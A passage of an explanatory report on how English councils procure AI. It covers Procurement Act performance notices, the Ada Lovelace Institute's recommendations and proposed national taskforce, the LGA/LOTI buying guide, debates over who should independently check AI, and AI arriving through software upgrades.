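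Few AI purchases are likely to be large enough for this rule to apply. The average AI contract across the UK public sector is worth about £2.3 million, based on Tussell's figures, or £1.9 million without the Met Office's supercomputer. A council can also decide that indicators are unsuitable, for instance when it buys off-the-shelf goods. "Light touch" contracts, which include those for many social care services, are exempt, so the rule might not cover a fall monitor supplied as part of a care service, whatever its price.

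Where the rule does apply, someone has to check the supplier's figures. Commercial directors in central government told the National Audit Office that departments gave very limited resources or priority to managing suppliers after awarding a contract.

The rules on publishing failures apply to most contracts above the Act's ordinary value threshold, but not to light touch contracts. *Guidance: Contract Performance Notices* (2025) requires a council to publish a notice within 30 days if a breach leads to damages, a settlement or the end of part of the contract. The same applies if a supplier performs poorly and doesn't improve after a proper opportunity to do so. If a breach ends the whole contract, the council publishes a termination notice instead, also within 30 days, according to the law firm BCLP's *Part 4 Procurement Act 2023*.

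These notices could help with one of the problems participants described. Public bodies used to depend on suppliers to declare their own past failures. A council can now look for published notices when a company claims success elsewhere. It will not find every poor contract, because a council that lets one expire may have nothing to publish.

A notice about a breach or poor performance can also affect a supplier's future work. For five years, other public bodies may choose to exclude the company from their procurements if they think the problem is continuing or likely to happen again. Welsh Government's *Guidance* (2026), which explains the same Act to public bodies in Wales, stresses that exclusion is meant to protect buyers from risk, not to punish the supplier.

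The government can also put a supplier on a national debarment list. The Debarment Review Service investigates and makes a recommendation, and a minister decides. If a supplier is listed for poor performance, each public body can still choose whether to exclude it. The list was still empty in May 2025, three months after the system began.

The first suppliers the government said it would consider were seven contractors accused of poor conduct in connection with the Grenfell Tower fire, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Procurement Act 2023* (2025). The law firm questions whether public bodies will use their optional powers against prominent contractors deeply embedded in supply chains, because of the disruption this could cause. The Grenfell cases had nothing to do with AI, but a council would face the same problem with an AI supplier if its staff could no longer work without the company's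 software.

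## The recommendations, the response and whether procurement can govern AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested nine practical steps in its first paper and a national taskforce in its second. The government does not appear to have replied to the taskforce proposal or acted on it. Other organisations have done some of the work, most usefully in a 2025 guide for council staff, but councils don't have to follow the guide and suppliers don't have to answer the questions in it. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells raises a more basic objection, arguing that public bodies buying AI are badly placed to check it.

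### The nine steps in the first paper

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed these steps in *Buying AI*:

- review and streamline the official guidance
- agree on definitions of the main terms, including "AI"
- improve governance, partly by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard format in which public bodies publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool
- pilot a standard algorithmic impact assessment for councils
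- set measures of success during procurement and check the product against them once it is in use
- clarify when and how to involve the public and experts
- train council staff to use and audit AI
- make clear what transparency requires of councils and suppliers
- define who is responsible for what, including between councils and companies

A council could train its staff or set measures of success by itself, but most of the recommendations depend on central government. The Institute rarely specified which part of government should act, though it thought the Crown Commercial Service, then the main national buying body, could design and pilot the impact assessment. It also repeated a National Audit Office recommendation that the government review its guidance, including the arrangements for independent technical checks on AI that public bodies buy. The Institute did not cost or prioritise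 its recommendations.

### The proposed taskforce

Machirori and Studman planned to make separate requests to different government bodies, but changed their minds after discussing the draft with officials and others who work on AI in councils. Many groups in central and local government were already working on the subject, but they were short of resources and struggled to share information in time, and some duplicated each other's work. What councils learned about the effects of AI on staff and residents did not always reach central government. Separate requests might have left these groups as isolated as before, so the researchers proposed a single National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government.

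Central government and councils would jointly own the taskforce, which would run for at least three years, starting when the Procurement Act came into force. Its members would come from the ministries responsible for local government and technology, the Treasury, the government's commercial bodies, the ICO, the EHRC and the Local Government Association. Machirori and Studman also suggested that council buyers join on secondment. They wanted the taskforce to publish findings as it worked and to stay in regular contact with suppliers.

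It would begin with four actions:

The taskforce would press regulators and lawmakers for consistent rules and for clear, practical documents. It could also encourage the government to give councils a way to seek redress when a product causes harm.

The taskforce would find out which AI products councils use, in which services and with what results. Combined authorities, which bring together several councils in an area, could act as case studies because they can collect evidence from their members and pass on lessons quickly. Residents could report their experiences. The taskforce would use this evidence to describe successful uses of AI and set limits that councils should not cross.

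**Contract templates and assessment frameworks.** Standard clauses would help councils obtain data that suppliers hold, and the taskforce would examine how companies get onto procurement frameworks. Machirori and Studman cite three American models: a California bill on automated decisions that never became law, a Colorado AI law that the state later delayed, and the work of the GovAI Coalition, a network of public bodies hosted by the city of San José.

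Training would teach council staff to question suppliers' claims about AI, and a panel of independent advisers could help councils that know little about the technology. The researchers accept that building these skills would take longer than the taskforce would last.

The argument for a shared body is that many councils negotiate with the same companies, and a good template would save each of them from drafting its own. But the taskforce would have no powers over suppliers. It could write a clause giving councils access to training data, but could not make a company sign it. Joint ownership might also make it harder to tell which body had failed to act on a request, which would have been clear under the original plan.

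### What the government did

The Local Government Association was "broadly supportive" of the first paper's findings, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*. The government does not appear to have published a response to the second paper's main proposal, and there is no sign of a taskforce with that name or purpose.

The government has taken smaller steps in the same direction. In April 2026 the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government held drop-in sessions on AI ethics to find out what was helping or hindering councils. As MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) explains, the ministry used the results to plan its next phase of work. It is funding the Local Government Association to produce an AI playbook for councils and standard assessment templates, which overlaps with the taskforce's third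 action. The ICO also plans to help with AI procurement, and Lepper (2026) reported in June that it would publish details "in the coming months".

The Conservative government said it would make the ATRS compulsory for government departments, and for the wider public sector "in time". Labour kept the policy after the 2024 election. Departments must now publish records, but the requirement does not appear to extend to councils, which can publish them voluntarily. A council checking a supplier's claims about its other customers might therefore find nothing, even if dozens of councils use the product. Machirori and Studman's participants also wanted a central record of the effects of AI in councils, which would be more useful to a buyer than a description of how and why another council uses a tool.

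The government had also promised AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI. It published a draft self-assessment tool for consultation in November 2024, shortly before *Spending wisely* came out. Machirori and Studman thought the tool could give buyers more confidence in a supplier, though it was voluntary. The Institute had earlier suggested that the scheme might become compulsory for companies selling to the public sector.

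The Local Government Association's consultation response, *DSIT Consultation*, objected that self-assessment undermined trust and called for more rigorous evaluation, particularly of high-risk uses. The association wanted central buying bodies to build the tool into procurement and perhaps coordinate third-party checks. It also proposed a local government centre for digital technology to help councils buy and adopt products, which could have done some of the taskforce's work. It is unclear whether the government finished AI Management Essentials, and there is no sign that suppliers to councils must use it.

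### A guide for council staff

The most practical response came from outside central government. In April 2025, the Local Government Association and the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) launched a guide for councils in England, according to UKAuthority's *LOTI and LGA launch guide for responsible AI in local government* (2025). The guide, which they developed with the ICO and the EHRC, covers data protection and equality law.

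The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* cites *Spending wisely* among its evidence that staff need more help to question companies, understand risks and write contracts. The Institute's paper did not necessarily lead to the guide, however. LOTI's *New guide to procurement, implementation and ongoing use of AI-based technologies* says the partners had worked on the guide "over the last year", so they probably began before the Institute published either paper. Jenny McEneaney of the Local Government Association and two members of the EHRC's staff also reviewed the Institute's first paper and took part in the research for the second, so ideas could have travelled in both directions.

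The guide has two sections for everyone involved in a purchase and four for particular roles. It encourages staff to bring in data protection and equality officers from the start, which addresses the complaint that councils consult specialists too late.

Commissioners and project managers have to consider whether something other than AI would achieve the same goal and, if they still prefer AI, explain why. For example, a council considering a fall monitor would have to compare it with grab rails or home visits. The guide also prompts buyers to look for evidence that the product has worked in similar circumstances and to decide how they will measure success.

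The guide suggests that procurement officers ask bidders to provide their own equality and data protection assessments. It also tells them to settle, before awarding a contract, whether the supplier may use the council's data to train its product. Officers who review the bids can ask whether the product's accuracy differs between groups and whether the supplier will test it on situations like the council's.

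Contract owners, who manage the supplier after the purchase, are responsible for getting useful results from it. In one of the guide's examples, a supplier reports that 95% of people are satisfied with its product. The council buys it but requires a breakdown by protected characteristic, which shows that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 who live in multi-generational households.

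The guide also partly addresses the problem of overlapping assessments by proposing that councils merge the data protection and equality assessments and voluntarily carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. If a supplier is worried about commercial secrets, the council may be able to sign a confidentiality agreement, although it would still have to comply with freedom of information law. Such an agreement could help with the blanket refusals described in *Spending wisely*.

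But the guide contains far more questions than answers. It does not specify how many missed falls a council should accept or how much accuracy can acceptably differ between groups. It advises officers to consult any AI specialists the council "employs or has access to", which is little help to a council that has none. The Local Government Association itself describes the questions as prompts rather than a complete list of what the law requires.

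A voluntary guide also cannot make a supplier cooperate. In the guide's longest example, a council interviews four companies about a chatbot. Two cannot answer questions about the equality duty or the diversity of their training data, and a third cannot guarantee that data will stay in the UK. The council chooses the fourth, which agrees to add translation software and provide monthly satisfaction figures by language. The questions work here because the council has several companies to choose from. Good Law Project counted 42 AI deals that public bodies had signed after only limited competition, in addition to those signed with no competition. A council buying under those conditions can still ask every question in the guide, but it may have nobody else to buy from if the answers are poor.

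### The Institute's later work

Since 2024 the Institute has paid more attention to whether AI improves public services once they have it. In March 2025 it published *Learn fast and build things*, a briefing based on more than 30 of its earlier publications. The Institute warned that the public sector and the wider community would accept AI only if it worked with "existing social systems, values and trust", according to Allott (2025), in *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*. It also called for proper evaluation. Even if a council follows every procurement rule, its social workers may not trust the product enough to use it.

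The Institute returned to evaluation in May 2026 with *Measuring up*, a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims that AI makes the public sector more productive. Government estimates of the possible savings run as high as £45 billion a year. Such figures can influence what public bodies buy as well as how much they spend. The briefing warns that a single estimate can help to "lock in technology choices for years to come" (quoted in Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

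The evidence behind these estimates is often weak, as the Institute's Imogen Parker explains in her article *Measuring up* (2026). Some studies ask people how much time AI has saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. Others break jobs into tasks and use AI to judge which of them AI could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* describes this method as circular, because the systems are assessing their own abilities. Studies also rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology, and researchers seldom follow up pilots to see whether the benefits last.

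Even a real saving may not improve a service. The Institute's small study of social workers found that AI transcription could reduce their paperwork and give them more time for the people they support. But some managers implied they might use the time to increase caseloads instead. Parker points out that this could put social workers under more stress and drive some out of the profession. Under a contract that measured only hours saved, both uses of the time would look equally successful.

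The briefing recommends reporting a range of results instead of one headline figure, and tracking service quality, errors and user satisfaction as well as time. It also recommends checking people's estimates of the time they save against what researchers observe. It is about national productivity claims, but a council could use the same methods in a pilot or a contract. They partly provide the measures of success that the Institute asked for in 2024.

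### The dispute over who should check AI

Sanchez-Graells objects that public buyers lack the skills to judge AI, which the Institute's own interviews support, and that they have a conflict of interest because they want the systems they are checking. He proposes that an independent authority do the checking instead. Training would help with the lack of skills but not the conflict of interest, since a well-trained buyer may still be under pressure to approve a product.

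In the chatbot example in *Responsibly buying AI*, the council has already cut its call centre and wants the chatbot to soften the effect on residents. It keeps some staff for older and disabled callers and turns down three suppliers, but buying nothing would leave everyone else with a reduced service and no replacement. The guide describes deciding not to buy as a "legitimate outcome", but that decision is harder to make once the savings are in the budget.

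The proposed taskforce could have a similar conflict. Its members would include the Treasury and the technology ministry, and the government they serve expects large savings from AI. Regulators and councils would also have seats, but the taskforce would not be independent in the way Sanchez-Graells wants.

Machirori and Studman see procurement as the point where the other controls on AI meet. A single contract can set out what equality law requires, limit the use of personal data and specify the evidence a supplier must provide. A council also knows things that a national body would not, such as how complete its care records are and which residents struggle with English. This seems right, but it is a stronger argument for involving councils in the checking than for relying on them to do it alone.

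The Ada Lovelace Institute does not claim that procurement can govern AI on its own. In its first paper, it argued that impact assessments need to be backed by regulation that forces a supplier to act if something goes wrong. It suggested turning guidance such as the Data Ethics Framework into legal requirements. In its second paper, it called for enforceable assurance for both AI products and procurement frameworks, meaning tests or audits that give a buyer grounds to trust a supplier's claims. It also asked the government to give regulators the powers and resources they need.

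The Institute and Sanchez-Graells agree that councils lack the necessary expertise and that contracts and voluntary guidance are not enough. They disagree mainly about who should examine the product. The Institute would strengthen the buyer's ability to do it, while Sanchez-Graells would give the job to someone with no stake in the purchase.

The two approaches could work together. Machirori and Studman suggest that outside assurance could save councils time assessing the underlying model, so they could concentrate on local conditions. An independent authority could do the same by checking a fall monitor's training data and general accuracy, while the council tested the monitor with its own residents. But after the Bridges ruling, a council cannot delegate its equality duty, so it would still need to make sure the authority's tests covered the people it serves.

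In September 2026, the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, also urged the minister for AI to regulate public sector AI systems in accordance with human rights (*ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, 2026). Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs supported the call. Such rules could apply to a system however a public body obtained it.

### AI added to existing software

Some AI never goes through procurement. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of councils that already use Microsoft software and may now find themselves using Copilot, an AI assistant based on a large language model. It calls this "slipstreaming" and expected it to continue as technology companies hurried to add AI to their products. Because the council has already signed the contract, it may not get the chance to ask about training data in a tender or to reject a bid. The Institute suggests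 that councils audit the AI functions in use across the organisation and decide how to keep them transparent.

The Local Government Association advises contract owners to require suppliers to tell them about any upgrade that might involve AI. The council can then update its equality and data protection assessments, or carry out new ones. This is a sensible clause for new contracts, but existing contracts may not contain it, and a single council may have little chance of persuading a company as large as Microsoft to add it. An independent authority would also miss these upgrades if it examined only new purchases. To cover Copilot, it would need the power to check AI that councils were already using.
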